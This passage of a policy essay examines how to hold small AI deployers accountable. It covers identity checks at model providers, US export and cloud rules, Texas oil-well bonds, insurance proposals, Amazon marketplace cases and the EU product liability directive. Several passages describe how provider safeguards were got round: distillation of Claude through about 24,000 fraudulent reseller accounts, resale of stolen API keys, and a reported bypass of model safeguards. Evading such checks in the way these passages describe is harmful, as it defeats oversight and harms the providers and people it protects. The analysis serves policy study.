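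That arithmetic holds only if every account needs verification. A customer whom OpenAI bans from a verified account could try again with an unverified one. A ban also applies only at the company that issued it. The same person can use the same passport to sign up with a competitor, because model providers have no shared list like the FCC's database of phone carriers.

### What happened to the checks in practice

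The largest published failure of identity checks was at Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The laboratories wanted Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through services that resell access.

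One of these resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. A new account replaced each one Anthropic banned. Accounts across the three campaigns averaged just under 700 exchanges each, which is not unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic saw the pattern only when it compared many accounts.

Anthropic still worked out who was responsible by matching internet addresses, request metadata and information from other companies, and says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. Investigators had connected much of Spiller's business in the same way, through one internet address. So tracing doesn't always require identity documents, although a laboratory whose staff have public profiles leaves more to match than two unknown people with a laptop.

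Anthropic competes with these laboratories and advocates export controls that would hurt them, which gives it a reason to make the campaigns sound alarming. The number of accounts could easily be too low, since it includes only those that Anthropic caught. The company said it had strengthened verification for education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. No figure for how many fraudulent accounts it found afterwards seems to be public.

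Microsoft had a different problem, because the accounts in its case were genuine. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of stealing API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, and using them to resell access to its Azure OpenAI service. Buyers then made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and two months later Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

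Microsoft could not have learned anything about the thieves by vetting the customers whose keys they stole, however thoroughly it did so. When keys are stolen, account security matters more than identity checks. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to sign in with a physical security key, which a thief would have to take from them, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic's Defense tier currently accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026, it will not accept API keys at all. These rules protect the restricted tiers, but most API customers still use ordinary keys.

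When a provider bans people or turns them away, it is hard to say how many switch to another provider or an open-weight model. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft seems to have published a figure.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim (2023) made the first detailed proposal for checking AI customers the way banks check theirs, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They set out who should check whom, and what the checks should look for. Microsoft had already called for a similar scheme, and a 2021 executive order had told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign account holders.

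They wanted the US government to put the duty on firms that rent out computing power, mainly the big cloud companies. It would apply only above a threshold, set by the total number of calculations a customer buys. They suggested starting at roughly the amount that went into models such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. The provider would establish:

- the company's legal name, registration, directors and senior managers
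- its beneficial owners, with their birth dates, home addresses and ID numbers
- the general purpose of the work and, where relevant, anyone to whom the customer sublets the computing power.

The provider would then check the answers against government registers, watch for changes in use, keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. If a customer approached the threshold gradually, warnings at 50% and 80% would give the provider time to start the checks.

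Egan and Heim drew several warnings from banking. American banks mostly ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. After the government required reports of transactions above $10,000, some customers began splitting larger sums into smaller ones to avoid being reported. An AI developer could likewise split an order among several cloud companies, so Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information, though they noted that competition law might make this difficult.

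The proposal also predicted that customers would use shell companies, and expressed hope that the new American register of beneficial owners would make it harder to hide behind them. The Treasury has since exempted American companies from that register and plans to delete what they reported. A cloud company that followed the proposal today would have to take the customer's word for much of the ownership information, or investigate it at its own expense.

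Egan and Heim's proposal was not meant for small deployers. It concentrates on training powerful models and excludes running finished ones, and a firm that rents someone else's model for a few hundred dollars a month is far below its threshold. Their reasons for having a threshold also count against simply lowering it. When a provider has a handful of customers who each spend tens of millions of dollars, it already negotiates every contract, and the government can investigate doubtful cases itself. Neither would be practical with millions of API accounts. The list of questions is most of what carries over to small deployers.

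### The American cloud rule and the order of June 2026

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, as Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* explains. The checks would have applied only to foreign customers, but they would have covered rented computing infrastructure in general, with no minimum size. The companies and resellers would also have had to tell the government when a foreign person used their service to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

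The rule was based on the 2021 order and a second one that President Biden signed in 2023. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place. That removed part of the basis for the reports on training, though the government could still have required the identity checks. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as proposed, and the rule does not appear to have taken effect since.

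Model providers first faced a comparable demand on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order followed reports that somebody had found a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch the models off for everybody to comply. It evidently could not sort its customers by nationality quickly, since Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that it could not block only foreigners at short notice.

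The department lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security problems, DW reported. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses the still-open legal question of whether a provider exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. The government's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggested that it does not, because the software stays where it is. Mayer Brown reads the Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress, as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked the power to regulate such access. The bill does not seem to have become law.

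If the department has the power, providers will have a strong reason to collect a passport from everyone who uses their best models. That would help enforcers trace people, but export control depends on a customer's nationality, while fraud enforcement requires recognising the same person when they return. The June order would not have blocked an American with three dissolved companies.

Europe's 2025 code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI models mentions limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. Providers can choose whether to use it, and the code itself is voluntary.

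### Privacy, exclusion and mistaken bans

Passport scans and face images are valuable to thieves, and a person can't replace a face after a leak. In *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, Constantin (2026) raised this concern about flagged users. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, who had sent them in to appeal decisions about their age. Other critics dislike Persona's retention practices or Peter Thiel's investments in both Persona and Anthropic.

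Anthropic says that it does not train models on the images or copy them to its own systems, and that Persona encrypts them and may use them only for verification and for improving its fraud prevention. Holding less data for less time would reduce the harm from a breach, but it would also prevent investigators from tracing customers. A provider could still enforce bans if it deleted the images and kept only a scrambled code derived from the ID number, which would be enough to recognize the same document if it were used again. Investigators would lose the photo and address, so the provider would have to decide whether tracing or enforcing bans matters more for different customers.

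The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people lacked official proof of identity. Others have ID that the checks reject. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that the check found a mismatch between a Taiwanese ID in Chinese and an account in English, then locked before the developer could try again with a passport. This is one unverified complaint, but software could easily make this mistake.

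For now the damage is limited, because someone who fails OpenAI's check can keep using what they already had. The damage would grow if providers checked every API customer. This would shut out many people in poor countries for whom a cheap API is the only practical way to start an AI business. Providers could let some of them in by accepting other evidence, such as a local business registration or a reference from a known customer, but this would mean more work and more fraud.

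Providers also make mistakes and can be slow to correct them. OpenAI says nobody can manually override an organisation's verification result and that it won't give further details about a decision. It allows appeals only in some cases. OpenAI has also admitted that it removed access from individual Daybreak members because of a fault in its own process. It apologised and invited them to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access.

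Anthropic has an appeal form and says its staff can investigate a ban, but some users say they do not know what they did wrong. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports complaints from Russian passport holders who lost their accounts after showing ID, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause. Its published grounds for a ban include opening an account from an unsupported location but do not mention a user's passport.

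Companies usually defend such secrecy by saying that an explanation would teach fraudsters what to fix. That justifies withholding the details of a test, but not refusing to have a person review the case. A deployer whose product depends on one model can lose its whole business while it waits. The more a law relied on providers to exclude people, the stronger the argument would be for a right to a reason and an independent review.

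### Customers behind a reseller

A reseller can pass every identity check and still sell access to the provider's model to someone nobody has identified. But ordinary resale is a large and legitimate part of the market, and a provider that refused to deal with resellers would lose many honest customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly forbid members of their cyber programmes from using their access to serve outside customers. OpenAI bars members from reselling Daybreak access or building it into anything for outside customers, and refers firms that want to do either to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires separate approval for each outside service. It may approve a security firm whose own staff operate Claude and give the client a finished report, or a defensive product whose users can't direct the model. It does not yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts,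 and a member who serves customers without approval can lose access altogether.

These rules sensibly match the risk, because a client who receives only a report has much less opportunity to misuse the model than one who can type anything. But a chatbot or writing tool is useful because its customers can type what they like. For these products, a provider could require the reseller to identify its own customers and attach a distinct code to each customer's requests. The provider could then block one bad customer without cutting off the rest, and a court could ask the reseller for that customer's name. Dishonest resellers would invent the codes, as the networks behind the 24,000 accounts surely would have, but honest resellers would have records to produce when a complaint arrived.

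### When the deployer runs its own model

None of these checks applies to a deployer who downloads an open-weight model. The deployer has no account with the model's maker and no key to cancel, and can remove the model's built-in refusals. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap at about three months in October 2025.

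Those months matter more for some uses than for others. The newest models are distinctly better at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, so restricting them gives defenders time to repair their systems before an open model catches up. Creating fake nudes from photos and imitating a voice don't require the newest models. Many undressing sites already run altered open-weight models, so stricter checks at OpenAI or Anthropic would not affect them. Stricter checks would probably make no difference to robocall scripts or simple scam chatbots either, because last year's models are good enough for both.

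Deployers who download one of the best open-weight models need several expensive chips to run it, and a firm with $50,000 would usually rent them. Some companies run open-weight models on their own machines and sell access through an API, and they could check customers' identities just as OpenAI does. A duty on cloud hosts like the one proposed in 2024, but covering all customers instead of only foreigners, would therefore reach many deployers whom the model's maker cannot.

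A cloud host would know less than a model provider about what its customer is doing. Egan and Heim point out that cloud companies market their services as private, and some have designed services that technically prevent them from seeing a customer's data. A host can count the hours of chip use and may be able to guess whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it has no good way to tell a fraudulent sales line from a homework helper. It would have to wait for a complaint. It could then supply the customer's name, shut the service down and refuse the same person next time.

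Web hosts and domain registrars can already do roughly that to undressing sites, and the sites' persistence suggests that its effect is limited. A deployer can move to a host in a country without the rule. Smaller models, including many that make images, can run on a good home computer without any host. The suppliers that can still act against such a deployer are those it needs to reach its victims and collect their money, such as phone carriers, app stores and payment companies.

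## Texas oil wells and money secured in advance

An identity check can establish who a deployer is, but it doesn't set aside money for the people the deployer harms. Some regulators therefore require financial assurance, which is money secured before a company starts work. The best evidence on how this changes companies' behaviour comes from oil and gas wells in Texas.

An oil well's output declines over the years, and when it stops, the owner should plug the well with cement to keep oil, chemicals and salt water out of the groundwater. Plugging costs thousands of dollars and earns nothing, so an owner with few other assets can save money by draining the well, dissolving the company and leaving an "orphan" well for the state to plug. Fines did not prevent this. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) cites a review that found Texas imposed about $5.2 million in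 penalties on producers in 2001 and 2002 but collected $1.7 million. The usual reason was that the company had closed and owned nothing.

### A bond for every producer

Texas began requiring bonds in 1991, but a producer with a clean record could pay a $100 "Good Guy Fee" each year instead. Producers chose the fee in about three-quarters of licence renewals. A 2001 law abolished it. From March 2002, each producer had to post security when it next renewed its annual operating licence, though until 2004 it could pay a much larger fee instead. The security was $2 per foot of well depth, or a flat $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more.

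Nearly all producers that posted security bought a bond rather than putting up their own cash. They typically paid an annual premium of 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value, but a producer with weak finances or a poor safety record could pay over 10% or even 15%, and might have to provide collateral too. On a $25,000 bond, a 2% premium is $500 a year and a 15% premium is $3,750.

A company's renewal month depended on when it had first applied for a licence, so the rule reached some companies almost a year before others for reasons unrelated to their safety. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses this timing. It compares departures from the industry just before and just after March 2002. It also compares the output of producers that already had bonds with that of producers still waiting to renew.

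### Who left, and what happened to their wells

The rule drove out an extra 5% to 7% of producers within a year, on top of the roughly 10% that would have left anyway, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. Most were small. Among long-established producers, 28% of the smallest fifth left in the rule's first year, up from 17% the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7%. The 2015 version of the study found that departing companies had broken water-protection rules 42% more often per well than those that stayed.

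Some of these producers could have stayed in business through a sister company. Boomhower checked for this by treating companies with recorded ownership links as one. The results barely changed, but the check would have missed any producer that hid its links.

Most of the departing companies' wells kept producing, and about 88% of their leases, which give a producer the right to drill on a piece of land, went to other operators. Much of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Among the smallest 80% of producers, those that stayed cut their output by about 5%, while the largest producers' output did not change. Boomhower suggests that some of the lost production may have been worth less than its cost to society.

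Environmental damage fell much more than output. Departing companies left 65% fewer orphan wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water rules fell by 25%, and blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations declined noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones. That fits Shavell's model, because large drillers already had plenty to lose.

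The environmental results are less certain than the results on departures because they mostly compare Texas before and after the law, and something else might have changed at the same time. Boomhower found no other new Texas rule likely to explain them. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison makes the estimated fall in blowouts smaller, but still large, at 51%.

### Deterrence without much compensation

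The bonds had these effects even though they covered only a small part of the damage a producer could do. A bad blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars. A $250,000 bond for 100 wells comes to $2,500 a well, while plugging one cost $20,000 to $40,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*. Energy analyst Trey Cowan reports that the average plugging cost in Texas had reached $55,629 by 2026.

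Much of the deterrence probably came from the companies that sold the bonds. They examined each producer, charged risky ones more and could demand repayment after a claim. A producer that could not find an affordable bond had to leave the industry, pay the larger fee while Texas still allowed it, or offer other security such as its own cash.

Taxpayers benefited much less from it. The United States has an estimated 2.1 million abandoned and unplugged wells, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* found that the money set aside in 15 states would cover less than 2% of the projected cleanup cost.

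Small bonds may also deter less as a well gets older. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that producers are especially likely to sell wells that bring in little revenue, often to companies with lower revenue than their own. Transferred wells produce about as much as others in later years, but their owners are less likely to plug them. Some of the wells that changed hands in Texas in 2002 may have gone to such owners. In Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Sarah Armitage argued for adequate bonds from the start of a well's life, when it should still earn enough to pay for them.

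### Bonds, letters of credit and insurance

A surety bond is a promise by a third company, the surety, to pay up to a fixed amount if the bonded company fails in a duty such as plugging its wells. The surety then tries to get its money back from the bonded company. The surety may also demand collateral from outside the business, which can put an owner's personal wealth at stake despite limited liability.

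A letter of credit is a similar promise by a bank. Liability insurance differs because the insurer expects to bear the loss itself and normally cannot recover the payout from the policyholder.

| | Surety bond | Letter of credit | Liability insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for it | The company, through a premium | The company, through a fee and usually collateral | The company, through a premium |
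| Who screens the company | The surety | The bank | The insurer |
| Who can claim | Usually the state, or others the bond names | The party the letter names, often a regulator | The company, for what it owes its victims; in some places the victims directly |
| Who bears the loss | The company, if the surety can recover the money | The company, if the bank can recover the money | The insurer, up to the policy limit |
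| If the company dissolves or goes bankrupt | The surety still owes the money | The bank still owes the money | The insurer still owes covered claims |

Section 91.104 of the Texas Natural Resources Code allows a producer to provide security in several forms, including a cash deposit or insurance for plugging a particular well, with the state as contingent beneficiary.

Surety bonds and letters of credit usually survive a company's bankruptcy because the surety or bank owes the money itself and the automatic stay does not normally cover it. But in 2015 the FCC refused to let satellite operators substitute letters of credit for bonds, because an operator's bankruptcy could make the letters harder to draw on. Any of these protections can also expire. Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a company that dissolves and stops paying premiums can leave later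 victims with nothing.

### A bond for the $50,000 deployer

The deployer in the opening example had $50,000 and a 10% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. A $30,000 precaution would have cut that chance to 2%, but because the deployer could escape judgment four times in five, the precaution would have saved it only $800 in expected liability.

Suppose a regulator makes this deployer deposit its $50,000 before launch, and victims can claim the deposit even if the company dissolves and its owners disappear. The precaution now saves the deployer $4,000, the same as if it could never escape. A deployer with a $1,000,000 deposit would save the full $80,000. The deposit restores all the deterrence lost to escape, as long as victims can tell whose product harmed them. It doesn't make up for the first deployer's lack of assets, so that deployer still skips the precaution.

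A $1,000,000 surety bond could persuade the deployer to take the precaution. If the surety expects to recover nothing from the deployer, it has to charge at least $100,000 to cover one that skips the precaution, but only $20,000 to cover one that takes it. The precaution costs $30,000 and saves $80,000 in premium. The precaution and the lower premium together cost $50,000, which is all the deployer has, so it could not afford the bond if the surety also charged for its own expenses. A surety that could not tell whether the deployer's staff checked the model's outputs might charge everyone $100,000, and then this deployer could not launch even if it meant to be careful.

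### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

In 2005, Shavell compared a rule requiring companies to own a minimum amount of assets with one requiring them to buy insurance. The minimum-asset rule reduces harm by keeping out those with little to lose, including some whose activity is worthwhile, but it does not make those who meet it more careful.

In the example, a deployer that skips the precaution and cannot escape judgment will launch any product that earns it more than $5,000, even though launching does more good than harm only if the product is worth more than $100,000. A rule that excludes this deployer is useful if the product is worth $20,000 and wasteful if it is worth $200,000. Shavell proved that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm. A company with $990,000 at stake behaves almost exactly like one with $1,000,000, so banning it would prevent almost no harm but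 stop some worthwhile activity.

Insurance can make people more careful, but only if the insurer can see how careful they are. Shavell gives the example of a person who has $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. Without insurance, that person expects to pay $1,000, a tenth of the expected harm. Compulsory cover of $500,000 would cost $5,000 at a fair price. If the insurer can observe precautions and adjust the premium, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.9% saves the person $500, rather than $100 without cover.

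Compulsory insurance can make things worse if the insurer cannot observe precautions, because the insured person no longer has to pay for the harm and the premium leaves them with less to lose. Shavell concluded that a minimum-asset rule may be better in that case. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, changed one assumption, so that care reduced the size of the harm instead of its probability. They found that the best policy could then be to ban judgment-proof people from the activity completely.

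Texas sureties could examine the state's detailed records of each producer's violations, as well as the producer's wells and finances. An insurer of a new AI deployer would have much less information.

### Letters of credit for phone carriers

In July 2026 the FCC asked whether phone carriers should have to provide a letter of credit to join the database that gives them access to the American network. It expected that banks would screen out some bad actors, that the need to approach a bank would discourage others from applying, and that the government would be more likely to collect penalties. It also expected that a carrier it had removed could not return immediately under another name, because the carrier would need a new letter.

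The last of these would have mattered to John Spiller, who prepared two new carriers while his stepfather's was winding down. His account was overdrawn, so he would have struggled to get a letter of credit for either, though a relative with savings might have obtained one.

The FCC has not proposed an amount. A $1 million letter of credit would cover only 400 illegal calls at the base penalty the FCC has suggested, $2,500 a call, so most of the benefit would have to come from the bank's screening. The FCC also asked whether the rule should apply only to foreign or new carriers, and whether to exempt companies that had operated for three years. The exemption would spare most established carriers the cost, but it would make older shell companies more valuable to fraudsters.

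The exemption could also weaken collection. The FCC described drawing on the letter to collect court-ordered penalties, and the Justice Department has up to five years to sue. If a carrier could drop its letter after three years in business, the money might be gone before the court ruled. The FCC has asked how long the letters should last and whether it could draw on them in other circumstances.

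Consumer groups led by the National Consumer Law Center had already supported the idea in May 2026, in comments on an earlier FCC proposal. They wanted a bond, deposit or letter of credit that could pay private judgments as well as fines, and said this would ensure that carriers in the database were "more than hollow shell companies".

### The case for insuring AI companies

The argument for requiring AI companies to buy insurance is that a judgment-proof company has no reason to buy it voluntarily. A requirement makes it pay regular premiums for losses it could otherwise have escaped. Trout adds that, besides setting prices, insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it or pay for safety research. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes.

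Insurance also gives companies a reason to be less careful, since someone else will pay. Trout argues that it reduces harm only when insurers' efforts outweigh this effect, and that they often don't. Critics have found that some insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

Trout expects insurance to work best for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. When a product hurts its own customers, they can stop buying it, so the company already has a reason to be careful. Trout therefore suggests requiring a few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. The proposal would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer using one would in effect be insuring itself.

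In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Benjamin Gil Friedman instead proposed that if a developer caused more harm than it could pay for, the other leading developers would jointly owe the rest. This would give each of them a reason to watch the others and press for common safety standards. American nuclear operators already share the cost of a very large accident in a similar way. But a careful developer would have to pay for harm caused by a careless competitor over which it might have little control.

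Insurers have been wary of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Optional exclusions for generative AI entered standard American policy wording in January 2026. Some specialists, including Trout's employer, cover AI risks, but if too few insurers offered cover, a law requiring it would amount to a ban. In Texas, supporters of a bill to soften the bond rule similarly said that many small producers could not find bonds at a reasonable price, according to a 2003 analysis by the Texas House Research Organization.

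### Small deployers

Trout and Friedman both write about a few rich companies that could cause a catastrophe, and neither proposal transfers easily to thousands of small deployers. A mutual insurer could closely inspect five developers but not every chatbot company. Small deployers also could not cover one another's losses, because they have little money and mostly don't know each other.

Insurers can price frequent, modest claims, such as those against small deployers, more easily than a catastrophe that has never happened. But many deployers use the same few models, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at once.

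Insurance would also fail to cover the worst deployers. Trout notes that injurers cannot buy insurance for intentional attacks or misuse, which would rule out coverage for phone fraud and most undressing apps. A surety bond can cover deliberate wrongdoing, because the surety tries to recover the money from the wrongdoer. Few sureties would knowingly back a fraudster, so if deployers needed a bond to operate, those refusals would keep fraudsters out.

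It is unclear who would enforce that condition. A Texas oil producer needs a licence and cannot move its wells to another state, but most AI deployers need no licence and can move in an afternoon. A law could require model providers and cloud companies to ask for proof of a bond before letting a customer exceed a certain level of use, but it would not reach deployers who run open-weight models on their own computers.

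Setting the amount would be harder than it was in Texas, where the state could count wells and measure their depth. Users are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of risk, since a homework helper and a legal-advice app with 1,000 users each could do very different amounts of harm. A regulator could set a separate rate for each use, such as a sum for every thousand automated calls, but deployers would then have an incentive to misdescribe their products or split their calls among several companies. A flat minimum for each company would make splitting more expensive, but it would also burden the smallest companies most.

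A surety that knows nothing about a new deployer's product would probably look at its owner's credit and savings instead. This would favour founders who own houses over equally careful founders who do not, and it could shut out many people in poorer countries. A regulator could exempt small deployers, but some harmful campaigns are small. Steve Kramer's recording of the fake Biden call cost $150, and the calls ended within one evening.

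## Online marketplaces and the question of who should pay

A bond helps victims only if the company was required to post one. When there is no bond and the company has vanished, victims look for another firm in the supply chain to sue. American shoppers hurt by goods from unreachable Amazon sellers have been suing Amazon for years, and their cases contain most of the arguments now made about model providers.

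### Three injuries and one defendant

In January 2015 Heather Oberdorf was walking her dog when the ring on its collar broke. The leash sprang back into her glasses and permanently blinded her left eye. She had bought the collar on Amazon from a seller called The Furry Gang. Neither she nor Amazon could later find a representative of the seller.

Pennsylvania makes sellers of defective products strictly liable, so Oberdorf did not have to prove that Amazon had been careless. She did have to prove that it was a "seller". In the Third Circuit's *Oberdorf v. Amazon.com Inc* (2019), a federal appeals panel decided that it was. The majority used four factors from an older case about an auction house:

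- **Whether the victim can sue anyone else.** Amazon let sellers contact customers only through its own site, which helped them hide, and it did not check that a court could reach them.
- **Whether liability would encourage safety.** Amazon could remove any listing or stop serving any seller.
- **Whether the defendant can stop defective goods more easily than the buyer can.** Amazon was the natural place for complaints to arrive.
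- **Whether the defendant can spread the cost.** Amazon could charge risky sellers more, and its contract already required them to reimburse it for claims.

The dissenting judge objected that the law does not make a firm liable merely because it can pay. The majority answered that Amazon's own practices had let sellers conceal themselves, and that if Amazon had had an incentive to keep track of them, it "might have done so".

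The court vacated the ruling that August to rehear the case, according to *The Cost of Business*, and later asked Pennsylvania's Supreme Court to settle the point. Mealey's (2020) reported that Oberdorf agreed to dismiss the case in September 2020, before the state court had answered.

Angela Bolger paid $12.30 on Amazon for a laptop battery from "E-Life", a name used by Lenoge Technology, a Hong Kong company. Amazon stored the battery, shipped it in an Amazon box and kept $4.87 of the price. The battery exploded, and Bolger spent two weeks in hospital with severe burns. When she sued, Lenoge received the court papers but never appeared in court. Serving another defendant, in mainland China, could have taken two to three years.

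In *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020), the California Court of Appeal held that Amazon could be strictly liable, whatever its role was called, because it had placed itself between the seller and the buyer. Amazon could press sellers to improve safety, and it was sometimes the only company a victim could reach. Less than a month before Bolger's laptop battery exploded, Amazon had permanently blocked the account of the seller, Lenoge, after safety reports about its laptop batteries. Amazon warned Bolger about the battery only after she had sued.

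California's Supreme Court declined to review the decision. A later California ruling applied the same reasoning to a hoverboard shipped by someone other than Amazon, according to Proskauer's *Another court gets on hover board with online marketplace liability*.

Texas reached the opposite result. A 19-month-old girl swallowed the battery from a remote control, which permanently damaged her esophagus. Her family had bought the remote on Amazon from "USA Shopping 7693". Amazon identified the seller as Hu Xi Jie and gave an address in China, but Hu never answered the lawsuit.

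In the Supreme Court of Texas' *Amazon.com, Incorporated v. Morgan McMillan* (2021), the majority held that in an ordinary sale, only a company that owned the product and transferred ownership is a seller. Amazon had stored the remote, taken the payment and arranged delivery, but Hu owned it until ownership passed to the family. The majority saw no clear way to hold Amazon liable without also making delivery companies and others who only assist with a sale liable.

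The Texas rule is easier to apply and companies can plan around it, but a marketplace can avoid liability by never owning the goods, however much else it controls. The California rule depends on what a company does, so liability is harder to avoid and harder to predict. McMillan's case also shows the limits of identity checks, because her family had a name and an address for the seller but still could not get the seller into court.

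### When a shop pays for a missing manufacturer

Several states had already written a version of fallback liability into their product laws. Under these laws, a shop is normally not strictly liable for a defective product it did not make, but it takes on the manufacturer's liability if the victim cannot collect from the manufacturer.

Under New Jersey's *§ 2A:58C-9*, a shop can escape strict liability by filing a sworn statement that identifies the manufacturer. It becomes liable again if it named the wrong company, or if the manufacturer has no known presence in the United States or no assets a court could seize. The same applies if the manufacturer is bankrupt and the victim cannot recover the judgment from what is left. Washington law makes the shop liable if no solvent manufacturer can be served, or if a court finds it highly probable that the victim could not enforce a judgment. West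 Virginia's exceptions, which FindLaw reproduces, include cases where nobody can identify the manufacturer despite a good-faith search.

These laws give shops a reason to buy from manufacturers that victims could find and that could pay damages. A solvent manufacturer still has to pay the full damages, so the laws don't weaken its incentive to be careful. But evidence that the laws have changed what shops stock is hard to find.

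It also matters who has to prove that the manufacturer is out of reach. The law firm Smith Freed reports that a Washington court put this burden on the claimant. Iowa appears to put it on the shop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Products Liability Issues*, an Iowa shop escapes strict liability "upon proof" that the manufacturer is within the state courts' jurisdiction and that no court has declared it insolvent. Iowa's approach makes more sense for anonymous or short-lived companies, because a shop usually knows far more about its supplier than an injured customer does.

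Texas also has a fallback rule. McMillan relied on it, but it did not help her because it covers only "sellers", and the court had decided that Amazon was not one. A bill would have closed this gap in Washington's fallback law by adding online platforms, but it does not seem to have passed.

### What the INFORM Consumers Act adds

Congress dealt with sellers' anonymity in the INFORM Consumers Act, which took effect in June 2023. It applies to sellers that make at least 200 sales of new or unused goods and $5,000 in revenue on one marketplace within 12 months. The FTC explains that the marketplace then has 10 days to collect the seller's bank details, tax number and contact information, and another 10 days to verify them. If a seller's revenue exceeds $20,000 a year, the marketplace must generally show customers the seller's name, address and contact details.

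If a seller doesn't provide the required information within 10 days of a warning, the marketplace must suspend the seller's sales. This resembles the FCC's rule for phone carriers, except that each marketplace keeps its own records, so a suspended seller can try another site.

Penalties for marketplaces have risen from an initial $50,120 per violation to $53,088, according to *FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case*, by the law firm Wiley. In that case, Temu agreed in September 2025 to pay $2 million. The government alleged that Temu had failed to show sellers' addresses and other details, and had not consistently given shoppers a way to report suspicious activity, according to the Justice Department's *Temu Agrees to $2M Civil Penalty and Injunction* (2025).

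The Act might have helped Oberdorf find The Furry Gang, if that seller was big enough to be covered. It would have done little for Bolger or McMillan, whose sellers were known by name but didn't respond, because it does not make a marketplace pay a missing seller's debts. It also covers only physical goods, so a marketplace for AI apps has no duties under it.

### The EU's order of liability

The EU has gone further by treating software, including AI systems, as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect when the technology is too complex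 for the victim to prove one.

Article 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets out who is liable:

| Company | When a victim can claim from it |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, such as a start-up selling an AI app under its own name | Whenever the product was defective and caused the harm |
| Maker of a component, such as a model provider | When the component was defective and made the product defective |
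| Importer or authorised representative | When the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Warehousing and delivery firm | When there is also no importer or representative in the EU |
| Distributor | When the victim cannot identify a liable company in the EU and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month |
| Online marketplace | On the same terms as a distributor, if consumers would reasonably think that it supplied the product itself |

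The model provider's place near the top matters to victims of small deployers. If a fault in the model made the app defective, the provider and the app's maker are each liable for the full amount, and the victim can collect from whichever has money. This applies even when the app reaches the model through an API. But a provider can avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the app's design or the app maker's instructions.

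A foreign provider's authorised representative is also a useful addition, because a victim could probably claim compensation from it under this directive, even though the AI Act does not make it pay the provider's fines. A representative with few assets would add little.

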